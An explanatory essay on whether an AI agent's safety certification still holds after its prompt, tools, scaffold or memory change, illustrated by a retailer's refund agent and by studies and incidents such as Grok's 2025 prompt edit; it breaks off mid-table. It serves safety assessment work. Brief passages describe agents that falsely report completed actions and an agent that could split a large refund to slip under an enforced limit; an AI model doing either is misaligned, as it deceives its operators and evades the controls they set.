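# Whether an AI agent's safety certification still holds when the system around it changes

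## What a safety certification of an agent covers

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it take several steps and act, for example by looking up an order or sending an email. Developers test agents for safety before customers use them. Some also pay an outside body to examine the evidence and issue a safety certification, a recorded decision that the evidence supports a stated claim about the agent. The tests are run on one combination of the model and its surrounding software. Companies then keep changing that software, often without changing the model.

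Suppose a retailer's customer-service agent answers questions about orders and passes its safety tests in March. Over 200 simulated conversations, some with callers who lie about who they are, it never gives out another customer's address and never agrees to a payment that company policy forbids. In April the retailer keeps the same model but adds a tool that pays refunds and edits the agent's standing instructions to have it settle complaints in the first conversation where it can. The retailer then has to work out how far the March result applies to the agent that customers now talk to. Some of it probably still applies, because the address tests had nothing to do with refunds, although the new instruction might make the agent more likely to give in to a persistent caller. The payment result looks much weaker, because the agent could not pay anyone in March.

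### The parts of an agent

Training sets the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns text into more text. Everything else in the agent is the surrounding system, and both of the retailer's changes are to that system. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an engineering guide from Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, says that evaluating an agent means evaluating the model and the code around it working together.

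At each step, the model receives a body of text called its context. Apart from technical settings, such as how random the model's output is, a change to the surrounding system can affect what the agent does only by altering the context or what happens to the model's output afterwards.

| Part | In the retailer's agent | How it reaches the model |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt (standing instructions) | "Settle complaints in the first conversation where you can" | Near the top of the context at every step |
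| Scaffold (the code that runs the model in a loop; some sources call it a harness) | The program between the customer, the model and the order system | Rarely as text of its own; it selects, orders and shortens the rest |
| Tools | Order lookup, refund payment | Names, descriptions and input formats at the start, results after each call |
| Permissions | The accounts and amounts the refund tool accepts | Sometimes as a description; the check itself runs outside the model |
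| Memory | Notes from a customer's earlier conversations | As notes that the scaffold or a tool loads |
| Retrieval sources | The returns policy and help pages | As passages that a search fetches |
| Environment | The order database, the payment service, the web | Through tool results |
| Peer agents | A courier company's delivery agent | Through messages and summaries |

A configuration is one exact arrangement of the model and all these parts, with every version fixed. The March and April agents are different configurations.

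*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop inside OpenAI's coding agent, and the retailer's agent would work in much the same way. When a customer writes that a kettle arrived broken, the scaffold gathers the instructions and tool definitions and puts the customer's message last. Codex also includes a message describing file permissions and network access. OpenAI's server combines these pieces into one prompt and adds its own system message, so the company that runs the agent does not write the whole context. The model then either replies or requests a tool call.

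Suppose the model requests an order lookup. The model can't run the lookup itself, so the scaffold runs it, adds the result to the context and queries the model again. The context now includes a $60 order and perhaps a passage from the returns policy, and the model requests a $60 refund. The scaffold passes the request to the payment service, which pays the refund. The loop ends when the model writes a reply without a tool call. If the conversation grows too long, Codex replaces it with a shorter list of items that represents it.

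Memory and other agents also add text to an agent's context. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* describes notes that an agent saves outside the context and reloads later, and helper agents that process tens of thousands of tokens (word fragments) and return a summary of one or two thousand.

The new refund tool changes every conversation, including those about lost parcels, because its description is always in the context. *Injection-Execution Dissociation* (2026), a study of attacks through agent memory, reports a case in which removing a tool changed a model's choice of action even though the model had never called that tool. The researchers noted this single case while correcting their test set-up, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

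### Result, claim, certification and configuration

The phrase "certified safe" runs together four things that a change can affect separately.

A test result records what one configuration did in a set of trials. Anthropic sketches a test for a support agent that handles a refund. The grading code checks for an identity check, a refund of no more than $100 and a confirmation message, and then checks that the ticket and the refund have the right status. The status check matters because an agent can, for example, say it has booked a flight when the database contains no booking. Results also vary between runs, so an agent that succeeds in 75% of trials will pass three in a row only about 42% of the time (0.75³).

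The test results don't fully support the safety claim. Suppose the retailer wants to say that its agent agrees to a forbidden payment in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. If each conversation has a probability *p* of failure, the chance of 200 clean trials is (1 − *p*)²⁰⁰, which stays above 5% until *p* reaches about 1.5%. So at the usual 95% confidence level, the March tests rule out only failure rates above about 1.5%. The retailer would need about 3,000 clean trials to support its claim, and even then the result would apply only to conversations like the ones in the test.

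A test can also measure less than its name implies. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), an audit of agent-safety benchmarks, compared scores from R-Judge, InjecAgent and AgentHarm and found that the three cannot be used interchangeably as a single safety ranking.

The certification is a decision that comes with terms. UL Solutions, a product-testing company, issues certificates that last three years, with annual surveillance, under its *Service Terms for AI Safety Certificate Services* (2026). The customer must notify UL whenever it changes the product, and UL decides whether the change needs further assessment. If the customer does not notify UL, the certificate is no longer valid. Under these terms, the retailer's April edits would not by themselves void the certificate, but failing to report them would.

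AIUC-1, which the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company launched in 2025, is aimed more directly at customer-service agents. Intercom says it holds the certificate, and the Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Ada* describes the scheme as covering "a specific AI system or product". Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* reports quarterly technical retests between annual audits. It also raises a conflict of interest, because the company writes the framework, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance based on them. The company's founders answer that it would bear the losses on certified agents itself.

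Readers of a certificate most easily overlook the configuration it covers. AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", so the vendor chooses which agent to certify, and with which tools and data flows, as Zeltser points out. He advises buyers to ask for those details and the model versions, since a certificate for "the agent" will usually not cover what they use. UL's certificate does not extend to a product that incorporates the certified one, so certifying a component of the retailer's agent would not certify the agent. A company can also have its management of AI certified, but under UL Solutions' *AI Management System Certification Service Terms* (2026), this does not certify the safety of any product. Model cards, the documents that developers publish about a model, mostly report tests of the model without an agent.

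### Three kinds of safety claim

How well a claim withstands a change depends a good deal on what kind of claim it is.

"The agent cannot pay refunds" is a claim of inability. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, define a capability roughly as something a system would usually succeed at if it tried. To succeed, an agent needs both skill, which comes largely from the model, and means, which come from its tools and permissions. The March agent could surely have filled in a refund form, but it had none until the April tool supplied one. The claim became false that day, and no further testing was needed to show it. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), on structured arguments that a system is safe, predicts that developers will rely on inability at first and lose that argument as models grow more capable. They can also lose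 it when the model stays the same but gains a new tool.

"The agent rarely agrees to a refund that policy forbids" is a claim about tendency, because the agent could agree to such a refund but usually doesn't. Any change in context could make such a claim false, so it is the hardest kind to carry over when the system changes. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young argue that a bare model's answers about hypothetical situations are a poor guide to what an agent built on it will do, because the agent has different inputs, different available actions, a live environment and different internal processing. They concede that the evidence is preliminary and the question still open. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adds that tendencies depend on the conditions of use, and in open settings those conditions keep changing, so evaluations based on past data can become outdated. The less a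 company knows about those conditions, the more its evaluation has to rely on what the agent can do. For the April agent, that would mean planning for any refund the tool allows.

An enforced limit is one that software outside the model applies whatever the model requests, such as a payment service rejecting any refund above $500. *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Stettler, Girardet and colleagues, 2026) tested such a limit with six models, ten trials each, on a request for a refund that was too large. In one arrangement, the agent had only hints in the tool descriptions, which a model may or may not follow. In another, the software that executes tool calls enforced a $500 limit, and no refund above that amount went through. The enforcing layer was simulated, and the team works for Skilder, which sells this kind of control. Firmer hints might make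 a model more careful, but the block does not depend on wording, so an enforced limit can still hold after an edit to the system prompt.

The limit does depend on how tool calls are routed. Cho and Gupta (2026) state in *SCAFFOLD* that an agent cannot use capabilities outside a boundary if every tool call passes through that boundary. A commercial version, AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, checks each request at a gateway outside the agent's code. The gateway blocks everything that no policy allows, but AWS promises enforcement only for traffic that goes through it. Similarly, Bolin explains that the Codex sandbox, which restricts what commands can touch, covers the shell tool that comes with Codex, but tools from outside servers have to enforce their own limits. If the retailer's new refund tool reached the payment service by a route that skipped the check, the $500 limit would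 fail even though no one had edited it.

Researchers have begun to certify the barrier itself. *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (2026) derives a bound on the risk of irreversible harm that holds, at a chosen level of confidence, for every controller (the model that picks the actions) its filter admits. Verification of one particular controller has to be repeated when that controller changes. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) found that a barrier that blocks forbidden calls improved compliance and preserved task success on simulated airline and retail service tasks.

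But an enforced limit covers only what someone wrote into it. The $500 rule does not stop a $60 refund to the wrong person, so the retailer still relies on the agent's tendency to avoid that mistake. *AgentStripes* (2026), a scheme for grading agents, also separates the presence of a control from the outcome of an attack on it, and a certificate may record only that the control is present.

The three kinds correspond loosely to the inability, trustworthiness and control arguments in *Safety Cases* (2024), though that paper is about catastrophes rather than smaller harms such as a bad refund.

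### Which changes count

The model stays the same in the retailer's case, as it does in the general question of how much a certification is worth after the surrounding system changes. Replacing the model is a larger change, because it alters how every context is turned into output, and it serves here mainly as a comparison for smaller changes. Confirming that the model has stayed the same takes some checking, since *AgentStripes* lists silent changes by the provider among the ways agents fail.

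Changes to the system count even if nobody at the retailer decided on them. The agent's memory fills with notes, a manufacturer edits a web page that the agent reads, or an outside tool server changes the list of tools it offers mid-conversation, which Bolin notes can happen. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) gives the example of a support agent that looks up order histories and falls back on generic advice whenever a request limit blocks the lookup. UL's terms require a customer to report product changes and anything else that may affect conformity, but the customer can report only what someone has noticed.

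There are three main positions on how to handle changes to the system around a certified agent. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, would test each configuration afresh, because one scaffold lowered one model's score on a benchmark by 16.8 percentage points and raised another's by 18.8. Cho and Gupta would keep any evidence that analysis shows to be unaffected by the change. In their example, a refund procedure moves to a region with stricter approval rules. The check on the format of the payment request remains valid, but the evidence that no approval is needed does not. Judging this requires a list of everything each test assumed. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) suggests replacing one-time approval with continuous certification, in which regulators monitor the system as it runs. That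 proposal is for models whose weights change in use, and it treats memory and retrieval as easier to repair, since an operator can delete a bad document. There is still some reason to use continuous certification for an agent whose memory grows every day, although a monitor that only reads logs will detect a forbidden refund after the money has been sent.

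## When old test evidence still supports a claim about a changed system

The retailer can use a March test result as evidence about the April agent only if the facts that made it good evidence in March are still true. Cho and Gupta turn this idea into a rule they call warrant-preserving evidence transport, which takes a few symbols to state.

| Symbol | Meaning | In the retailer's case |
|---|---|---|
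| *e* | An item of evidence | 200 simulated conversations in March, none of which gave out another customer's address |
| φ | The claim that *e* should support | The agent gives out such an address in at most 1.5% of conversations |
| *c*₁, *c*₂ | The old and new settings: the configuration plus its tasks, users and conditions | March and April |
| *R*(*e*, φ) | The premises, meaning every fact that must hold for *e* to support φ | Same model, same instructions, similar callers, grading code that recognizes an address |
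| Pres(*r*, *c*₁, *c*₂) | The result of checking whether premise *r* still holds | True, false or unknown |

The evidence transfers if it supported the claim in the old setting and the check returns "true" for every premise in *R*(*e*, φ). A single "unknown" or "false" blocks the transfer. In Cho and Gupta's refund example, the record of an earlier refund that settled correctly ends up as "unknown" because nobody has established that payments settle the same way in the new region. However, they still count a failed test as a possible reason against the claim after it has stopped qualifying as support, since otherwise a developer could hide failures by declaring them out of date.

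Under this rule, the retailer's address result no longer supports the claim. The retailer edited the instructions, so the premise "same instructions" is false. It could reply that the evidence never needed identical instructions, only the absence of any instruction that makes the agent give in to persistent callers. But "settle complaints in the first conversation where you can" might be such an instruction. Until someone tests it, the answer is "unknown", which counts as no. A March test of whether the lookup tool returns the right order for a given order number still supports its claim, because it depends only on code and data that the retailer didn't change.

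### The list of premises has to be complete

Cho and Gupta back the rule with a conditional proposition. Evidence from the old setting stays admissible in the new one if the step from evidence to claim was originally valid, the list *R* contains every premise that step needs, each premise still holds, the evidence and the thing tested are still the same items, and no new finding undermines the evidence or the reasoning. The proof is short. If the list is complete and everything on it still holds, then everything the reasoning needed still holds. As Cho and Gupta say, nearly all the difficulty therefore lies in making sure the list is complete. The proposition also does not establish that the claim is true. The 200 clean March conversations are compatible with an agent that gives out an address once in 200 conversations, and they remain so after a proper transfer.

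Their first counterexample is a test that checks whether a backup file exists and has the correct checksum, a number computed from the contents to reveal corruption. A database upgrade then changes the storage format. The file still exists and the checksum still matches, so the old evidence is still valid under the rule, but nobody can restore the backup. The list left out whether the backup can be restored, which is the reason for having one. Cho and Gupta call this the method's fundamental limitation, not an edge case.

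In the other counterexample, a reporting procedure passes its tests on a staging system, a copy kept for trials, where it can only read data. The company then runs the same procedure in production with permission to delete. The evidence about the format of its reports may well still apply, but the evidence that it cannot damage data does not. Evidence can transfer in one direction only. The claim that the procedure cannot damage data would still hold after a move from production to staging, because an agent with read-only access cannot delete anything. Cho and Gupta warn that evidence from production does not automatically cover a test version with fewer privileges either, so the direction in which evidence transfers has to be settled for each claim.

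When a system changes repeatedly, test evidence from March may properly pass a check for reuse in April and another in May, yet still not support a claim about the May system. This can happen either because both checks overlooked the same dependency or because the April check is out of date. A company that edits its agent every week could approve reusing old evidence after each of fifty small changes and end up with an agent very different from any version it tested.

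Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, give a reason to doubt that any general software method can produce the complete list. They consider an agent that runs a harmless program and, if that program ever finishes, runs a dangerous one. Predicting whether this agent is safe requires predicting whether the first program finishes, and no algorithm can do that for every program. With limits on memory and running time, the question becomes answerable in principle but remains intractable. The result rules out a checker that works for all possible agents, including ones designed to be hard to check, but it doesn't show that a careful engineer will miss something in a particular case, such as the retailer's one agent with two tools. It also concerns proof, whereas most claims about agents are statistical.

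Cho and Gupta conducted no experiments. They illustrate the saving with an invented invoice-processing case in which nine of twelve results still hold, and they acknowledge that existing approval systems that track versions might make the same decisions at the same cost. Software engineers have long used similar reasoning to choose which tests to repeat after a change.

Another complaint is that the rule discards too much evidence. IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronic systems, accepts a record of past use only for an identical system under identical conditions. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*, think one could reasonably call this "too Draconian". Small changes can ruin a system's reliability but rarely do, so the old record is only a little less relevant. They say the hard part is quantifying how much less. That seems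 right, so anyone who wants to give old evidence partial credit needs statistics.

### Counting the runs that a change can affect

Suppose the retailer had run 3,000 independent simulated conversations in March and seen no forbidden payment. The calculation used earlier for 200 trials would then give a 95% upper bound of about 0.1% on the failure rate.

Now suppose the retailer makes a change that can affect only a share *q* of conversations. Imagine the old and new agents side by side, with the same customers and the same random draws inside the model. A conversation that never meets the changed part goes exactly as before. New failures can occur only in the affected share, and at worst every one of those conversations fails:

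new failure rate ≤ old failure rate + *q*

With *q* = 2%, the bound rises 21-fold, from 0.1% to 2.1%, even though nobody has seen the new agent do anything wrong.

A little testing removes most of the increase. The retailer can limit its new tests to the affected kind of conversation, and 60 clean runs bound the failure rate there at about 5%. These conversations make up 2% of the total, so they add at most about 0.1% to the overall failure rate. Adding the 0.1% from the old tests gives about 0.2%. Each of the two bounds has a 5% chance of being wrong, so both hold together with at least 90% confidence. A retailer that wants 95% overall can compute each bound at 97.5%, which raises the total to about 0.24%. Without any old evidence, reaching 0.2% at 90% confidence would take about 1,150 clean runs of the new agent instead of 60.

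The calculation requires the retailer to know *q*, which can change, for instance if customers learn that the agent now pays refunds and come to it for that reason. It also requires the 60 test conversations to resemble the affected conversations that real customers will have.

The 3,000 runs also have to be independent, but simulated conversations often share templates, a simulated customer and a grader. Cho and Gupta quote a standard formula in which *n* observations, with correlation ρ between each pair, carry as much information as *n*/[1 + (*n* − 1)ρ] independent ones. They offer it as an illustration, not a working estimator, because the correlation is usually unknown. At a correlation of 0.01, the retailer's 3,000 runs would carry as much information as about 97 independent ones, and 97 runs without a failure put an upper bound of about 3% on the failure rate. Treating the runs as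 independent would then cause an error larger than the whole effect of the change.

### Why a small change can affect every run

In a conventional program, engineers can estimate *q* by recording which runs execute the changed code. This doesn't work for agents because the model takes in everything in its context at every step. Franco and Gershenson formally describe an agent's choices as a function that takes the whole context, meaning the original request and every tool output so far, and returns the next action. Their description allows any piece of text in the context to influence any kind of action.

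The agent calls the April refund tool when a customer asks for a refund, perhaps in 2% of conversations, but the tool's description is in the context of every conversation. This makes *q* equal to 1, so the bound is the old rate plus 100%, which doesn't limit the new rate. The new instruction to settle complaints quickly also makes *q* equal to 1.

A related difficulty arises for software that sits between a model and its tools and decides which proposed actions to carry out. When the tools are in the same state, the model may propose different actions depending on the history it has seen. Zhong and Zhu (2026) prove in *AI Harness* that if an engineer ignores this history and lists every action the model could propose in each state, a safe system can become impossible to certify, even though the list is complete.

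Their smallest example has two states and two histories. In one state the action "left" is safe and "right" is fatal, and in the other the reverse is true. With one history the model always proposes "left", and with the other it always proposes "right". As long as each history occurs only in the state where its action is safe, the agent can run forever without harm. If the engineer discards the histories, both actions look possible in both states, and neither state can be certified. So changing only what the agent remembers can affect a certificate, even when the tools and their data stay the same.

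A small change need not have wide effects. A model that has read about a refund tool may answer a question about a lost parcel exactly as it did before. The bound is very pessimistic because it treats every conversation with a changed context as a possible failure. A less pessimistic version replaces *q* with the total variation distance between the two agents, which is the largest gap between the probabilities they give to any set of outcomes. If the new description alters what happens in only 0.05% of conversations, the failure rate can rise by at most 0.05 percentage points. But the retailer would need thousands of runs of the new agent to establish that the distance is so small, and it could use those runs to count the failures directly.

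The scaffold can sometimes make *q* small again. If it adds the refund tool's description only after a customer asks for money back, most other conversations have the same context as in March. Claims about enforced limits don't have this problem, because they depend on the route a tool call takes, not on the text the model reads. For a claim about what the agent tends to do, though, Cho and Gupta's rule has much the same result as Gringras's advice to test each configuration afresh when an edit changes text that appears in every conversation.

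### Certifying a part under stated assumptions

Assume-guarantee reasoning is a standard way for engineers of large systems to avoid retesting everything. They certify a component on the assumption that its surroundings behave in a stated way, then check separately that the surroundings do. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) gives an example close to the retailer's. The assumption is that a policy service supplies valid information about what the agent may refund, and the guarantee is that the agent then refunds only within the authorized limit. If the retailer replaces the policy service and shows that the new one also supplies valid information, the existing evidence about the agent still applies.

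*CONTINUITY* (2026) requires each guarantee that a component in a chain relies on to come from a valid earlier component or an authenticated starting point. This is close to Cho and Gupta's rule, but under *CONTINUITY* the people who certify a component write down its premises in advance, while they still remember what they assumed.

Guarantees about language models are rarely certain, so *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) attaches a probability to each one. Its example is a care-home robot with separate checks on its instructions, its surroundings and its movements. If each check holds with 99% probability, all three hold together with at least 97% probability, whether or not their failures are related, because the chance that any of them fails is at most the sum of the three 1% risks. With twenty such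 checks, the guaranteed minimum falls to 80%, and with a hundred it falls to zero. Bensalem and colleagues also name three unsolved problems: how to estimate these probabilities from runs that are not independent, what to do when conditions drift after deployment, and how to extend the scheme to several agents. A company that keeps editing its agent is likely to face at least the first two.

Zhong and Zhu ran 450 episodes under each of four arrangements. In 22 of the 450, about 5%, the model's proposals fell outside the set that their guarantee assumed, so the guarantee did not apply. In the other 428, the complete arrangement had no violations, and the researchers could verify that every task was finished. But a change to the surrounding system can remove the evidence while the behavior stays almost the same. When they removed the check on what each tool call had actually done, the agent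 still finished 410 of the 428 tasks, but they could certify none of them, because a call that worked and a call that did nothing returned the same acknowledgement.

Even a contract that the agent always keeps may not cover what the agent's owner cares about. In an example from *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026), the agent records a payment as within budget, but this record does not establish that the service charged no extra fees. Someone has to accept responsibility for whatever the contract leaves as an assumption.

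Components that are safe separately can also be unsafe together. Suppose the retailer's agent can read customers' addresses but cannot contact anyone outside the company, and a courier's agent can message anyone but has no addresses. Neither can leak an address alone, but together they can once they are able to talk to each other. Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, proves that two agents that each cannot reach a forbidden outcome may reach it jointly if the outcome needs a capability from each. Spera concedes that the mathematics is not new and that security researchers have studied such combinations of privileges for decades. He also reports that 42.6% of 900 recorded multi-tool tasks from two public benchmarks contained a step that needed several capabilities at once. That figure counts ordinary dependencies, such as needing both a price and a visa check before booking a flight,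 rather than harms. Spera works for a company, Minerva CQ, and has a provisional patent on the method.

A defender of assume-guarantee reasoning could answer that the example only shows a badly written contract. The claim that the retailer's agent cannot leak addresses assumed that nothing it communicates with has an outside channel. Had the contract stated that assumption, connecting the courier's agent would have visibly violated it. Spera replies that neither component violated its guarantee, which is true, but his own method rather supports the defender. Given a full list of capabilities and the ways they combine, a computer can quickly work out everything that two agents can reach together. So evidence about the parts can support a claim about the whole if the list is complete, which is the same condition that Cho and Gupta's proposition depends on.

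Developers who do not trust their list can test the assembled system. *Sports Agent* (2026) describes a data-analysis agent that edits its own components and simplifies itself by merging or retiring some of them. Several simplifications take effect together, and the evidence for each one does not show their joint effect, so the system replays the simplified version on held-out tests and accepts it if the score drops by no more than a fixed margin. New or modified behavior must instead raise the score by more than the measurement noise. Replaying the whole system can catch interactions that nobody listed, but it is a weak check on rare failures. A new kind of forbidden refund that occurs once in a thousand conversations would hardly change the average score.

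### How much the old record is worth

Engineers often believe that a new version is no worse than the old one but can't prove it. In *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020) calculate how much that belief supports a claim about the new version's reliability. They have in mind systems such as the software that shuts down a nuclear reactor, where the old version has run for years and the new one has the same job. The assessor states a few beliefs, such as "I am 99% sure that the old system fails on at most one demand in a thousand" and "I am 90% sure that the new one is no worse". The method then gives the worst result across all probability distributions that fit those beliefs.

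These are their results for an assessor who is 99% sure that the old system's failure probability is at most 0.1%:

| Confidence that the new system is no worse | Clean runs of the new system | Worst-case expected failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0 | 11.1% |
| 90% | 10 | 0.51% |
| 90% | 1,000 | 0.104% |
| 100% | 0 | 1.1% |
| 100% | 10 | 0.14% |
| 100% | 1,000 | 0.10% |

The old test record is weak evidence without new tests, but combining it with a few new tests gives much stronger evidence than either alone. If there is a 10% chance that the old record no longer applies, the worst case is that the new system fails every time when it doesn't. Ten clean runs make that possibility very unlikely and lower the worst-case chance of failure from 11% to about half a percent.

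The figure then stops at 0.1%, however many clean runs follow, because the assessor never expressed any belief that the old system was better than that. To go lower, the assessor has to specify more about the old system, for example a full probability distribution for its failure rate. Littlewood and colleagues work through such cases and find that the benefit depends heavily on how confident the assessor is that the new system is no worse than the old one. At 90% confidence, 100,000 clean runs of the new system support a failure probability of about 0.011%. A conventional test that ignores the old system reaches the same figure, at 99% confidence, after about 40,400 runs, so the old evidence saves no testing in this case. If the assessor is certain that the new system is no worse, 100,000 runs support a figure for which the conventional test needs 175,000, a saving of a little under half.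 These comparisons are rough because the first method gives an expected value and the conventional test gives a confidence bound.

Old evidence saves far more testing if the assessor can also argue that the old system may have no faults. If the assessor is 95% confident that it has none and 90% confident that the new system is no worse, 100,000 clean runs support a failure probability of about 0.00006%. The conventional test would need about 7.5 million clean runs to support the same figure. It can be reasonable to believe that simple shutdown software has no faults, but this is hard to believe of an agent whose results vary from run to run.

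They also warn that one seemingly cautious shortcut is optimistic. An assessor who is certain that the new system is no worse than the old one might start with the old system's distribution and update it with new tests. In one of their examples, the worst case after 100,000 clean runs is 0.0026%, but the shortcut gives about 0.0009%. The gap arises because a system that is "no worse" can still be mediocre in just those cases where the old one would have been terrible, and it takes more clean runs to rule out a mediocre system than a terrible one.

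The retailer has kept its model and changed what surrounds it, which resembles moving the same system to a new environment. Littlewood and colleagues believe their mathematics also applies to that case. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, apply the approach to a self-driving car that has driven safely through the winter and now faces summer. They object to the usual choice between reusing all the old evidence and discarding it. In their example, the assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter, and 1,000 clean winter scenarios replace about 120 summer ones. If the car also has 200 clean summer scenarios, those 1,000 winter scenarios raise confidence in the safety claim from 84% to 90%, and further winter driving adds less and less. They leave changes to the car's own software for later work.

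In extreme cases, more evidence from the old system can lower confidence in the new one. In one set of calculations by Salako and colleagues, this happens after roughly half a billion failure-free runs of the old system. Beyond that point, the worst case is that if the old system is extremely reliable, the new one is just bad enough to miss its target. They agree that nobody would sensibly believe this, but nothing the assessor has stated rules it out. The assessor can rule it out by stating more, if the evidence justifies it.

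All these results depend on confidence that the new system is no worse than the old one, and Littlewood and colleagues know of no case in which anyone has expressed that confidence as a number. Some changes give good grounds for confidence. Salako and colleagues point to adding an independent safety monitor to an existing system, since the new system should then fail only where the old one did. For a payment limit outside the model, this argument covers little more than single refunds above the limit, because the refusal goes back into the agent's context and the agent might respond by splitting one large refund into two small ones.

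Engineers have misjudged the effects of changes to systems simpler than AI agents. Ariane 5 reused the inertial platform, the unit that tracks a rocket's motion, from Ariane 4 because engineers wrongly believed the new rocket would be no more demanding. With agents, even the direction of an effect is hard to predict. Gringras found that the same scaffold lowered one model's score and raised another's. Salako and colleagues would estimate the chance that a change makes a system worse from how often similar changes have made similar systems worse. For agents, this means using cases where developers changed a prompt, a tool or a memory and measured the result.

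## Changes to the system prompt and the scaffold

The retailer's April edit added one sentence to the system prompt. In 2026, several research teams measured the effects of edits that size by changing only the wording and keeping the model and tasks the same. Others changed the scaffold instead.

### Edits to the system prompt

In *History Anchors* (2026), models read 100 scenarios in which an agent had already taken three harmful steps, then chose the next action from four options. With a neutral system prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 never chose an unsafe action. When the researchers added one sentence asking the model to stay consistent with the earlier behavior, the same four models chose an unsafe action in 91% to 98% of the scenarios.

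By the calculation used earlier, 100 clean trials rule out failure rates above about 3%. That bound was correct for the neutral prompt but no longer applied once a single sentence was added. A reviewer might well approve the sentence, since companies usually want an agent to behave consistently. The sentence probably does harm only when the agent's history is already bad, so a test that starts every conversation from scratch could miss it.

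The sentence's effect also differed between models. It raised Claude Haiku 4.5's unsafe rate by only 14 percentage points. Even under the neutral prompt, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview chose unsafe actions in 76% of scenarios and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 48%, and the sentence raised both rates to nearly 100%.

Instructions to behave safely also have uneven effects. In *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents* (2026), researchers told agents to always prioritize the user's safety. At the start of a session, this raised the safety rate of Llama-3.1-8B from 5.7% to 14.8% and that of the larger Llama-3.3-70B from 23.6% to 60.6%. A developer who cuts such an instruction to save money could presumably lose the whole gain. With the instruction in place, the smaller model's rate rose to 87.4% after a run of ordinary tasks, so for that model, when the test came in the session mattered far more than the instruction.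 *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) similarly found that warnings in the prompt made attacks less successful for most models and kinds of risk, but helped Claude models little because attacks on them rarely succeeded anyway.

Two edits that each help on their own can interfere with each other. *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (2026) varied the system prompt and the user's request separately, giving each either neutral or security-minded wording, and measured recall, the share of true cases that the model catches. With neutral wording in both, Gemini 3 Flash caught 52.8%. Security wording raised this to 67.4% when used only in the request, and to 98.5% when used only in the system prompt. With security wording in both, recall was 85.7%, so adding it to the request raised recall under the neutral system prompt but lowered it under the security-minded one. Gemini 2.5 Flash showed the same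 pattern. A developer therefore can't test two edits separately and add up the effects. Recall ignores false alarms, so these figures don't show which wording is best overall.

A developer who expects to keep editing a prompt could test a range of wordings in advance, using a design like the one in *Mind the GAP* (2026). Each scenario runs with three endings to the same system prompt: one adds nothing, one tells the model to check that an action is authorized before calling a tool, and one encourages it to call tools proactively. The last ending pushes the model in roughly the same direction as the retailer's instruction to settle complaints quickly. If the agent agrees to no forbidden payments with any of the three endings, the retailer has some reason to expect the same from wordings in between. The retailer would still have no evidence about sentences that have little to do with caution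 or eagerness, such as the one in *History Anchors*.

### The Grok incident

In May 2025 a prompt edit caused a public failure in Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X. xAI said the edit was made at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14. The company called it "an unauthorized modification" that "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic", and said it violated internal policies and core values. Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts* quotes part of xAI's statement, and IT-Online also quotes it.

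The edit concerned one topic, but it affected conversations about others. When a user asked Grok to confirm the baseball player Max Scherzer's salary, it replied by discussing "white genocide" in South Africa, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*. Such replies stopped within a few hours. BetaNews' *Elon Musk’s xAI admits Grok AI was manipulated* reports that xAI admitted the change had skipped its normal code review. The company also promised to publish Grok's system prompts and tighten its procedures.

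This was not a controlled experiment, and the explanation comes from the company responsible, but it fits the earlier point that text included in every context can affect every conversation. Ezell and colleagues list the system prompt among the factors that can cause whole classes of incidents, and use Grok as an example.

Publishing and reviewing prompts did not prevent further problems. In July 2025 Grok began calling itself "MechaHitler", and xAI removed another directive from its prompt, according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR that language models do not "precisely understand their system prompts". If he is right, even a careful reader can misjudge what a new prompt will do, and someone has to run the agent with it to find out.

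A company could cheaply catch an unauthorized edit like the one in May by automatically comparing the live prompt with the certified one every few minutes.

### How a scaffold changes the question

Gringras kept the models and the questions fixed and changed the scaffold. His study, which he revised in October 2026, covers six models and four sets of safety questions:

- BBQ has 800 questions that invite an answer based on a social stereotype.
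- TruthfulQA has 817 questions about common misconceptions.
- XSTest and OR-Bench together supply 125 requests that a model should refuse and 375 that it should answer.
- The sycophancy set has 500 questions on which the user has made an opinion clear, and the safe answer is the one that resists the pressure to agree.

Each model answered directly and through three scaffolds. In ReAct, the model alternates between reasoning and using simple tools. In the critic scaffold, a second copy of the model reviews the answer, and the first may revise it once. In map-reduce, the model splits the question into parts, answers each in a separate call, and then combines the answers. After exclusions, 60,112 scored answers remained. The largest exclusion was 2,000 sycophancy answers that came from Gemini 2.5 Pro instead of the intended Gemini 3 Pro, an example of how hard it can be to keep the model fixed.

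The table gives the share of safe answers with direct calls and the percentage-point change under each scaffold. The last column covers only the sycophancy questions.

| Model | Direct | ReAct | Critic | Map-reduce | Map-reduce, sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.2% | −2.0 | −1.3 | −15.5 | −16.8 |
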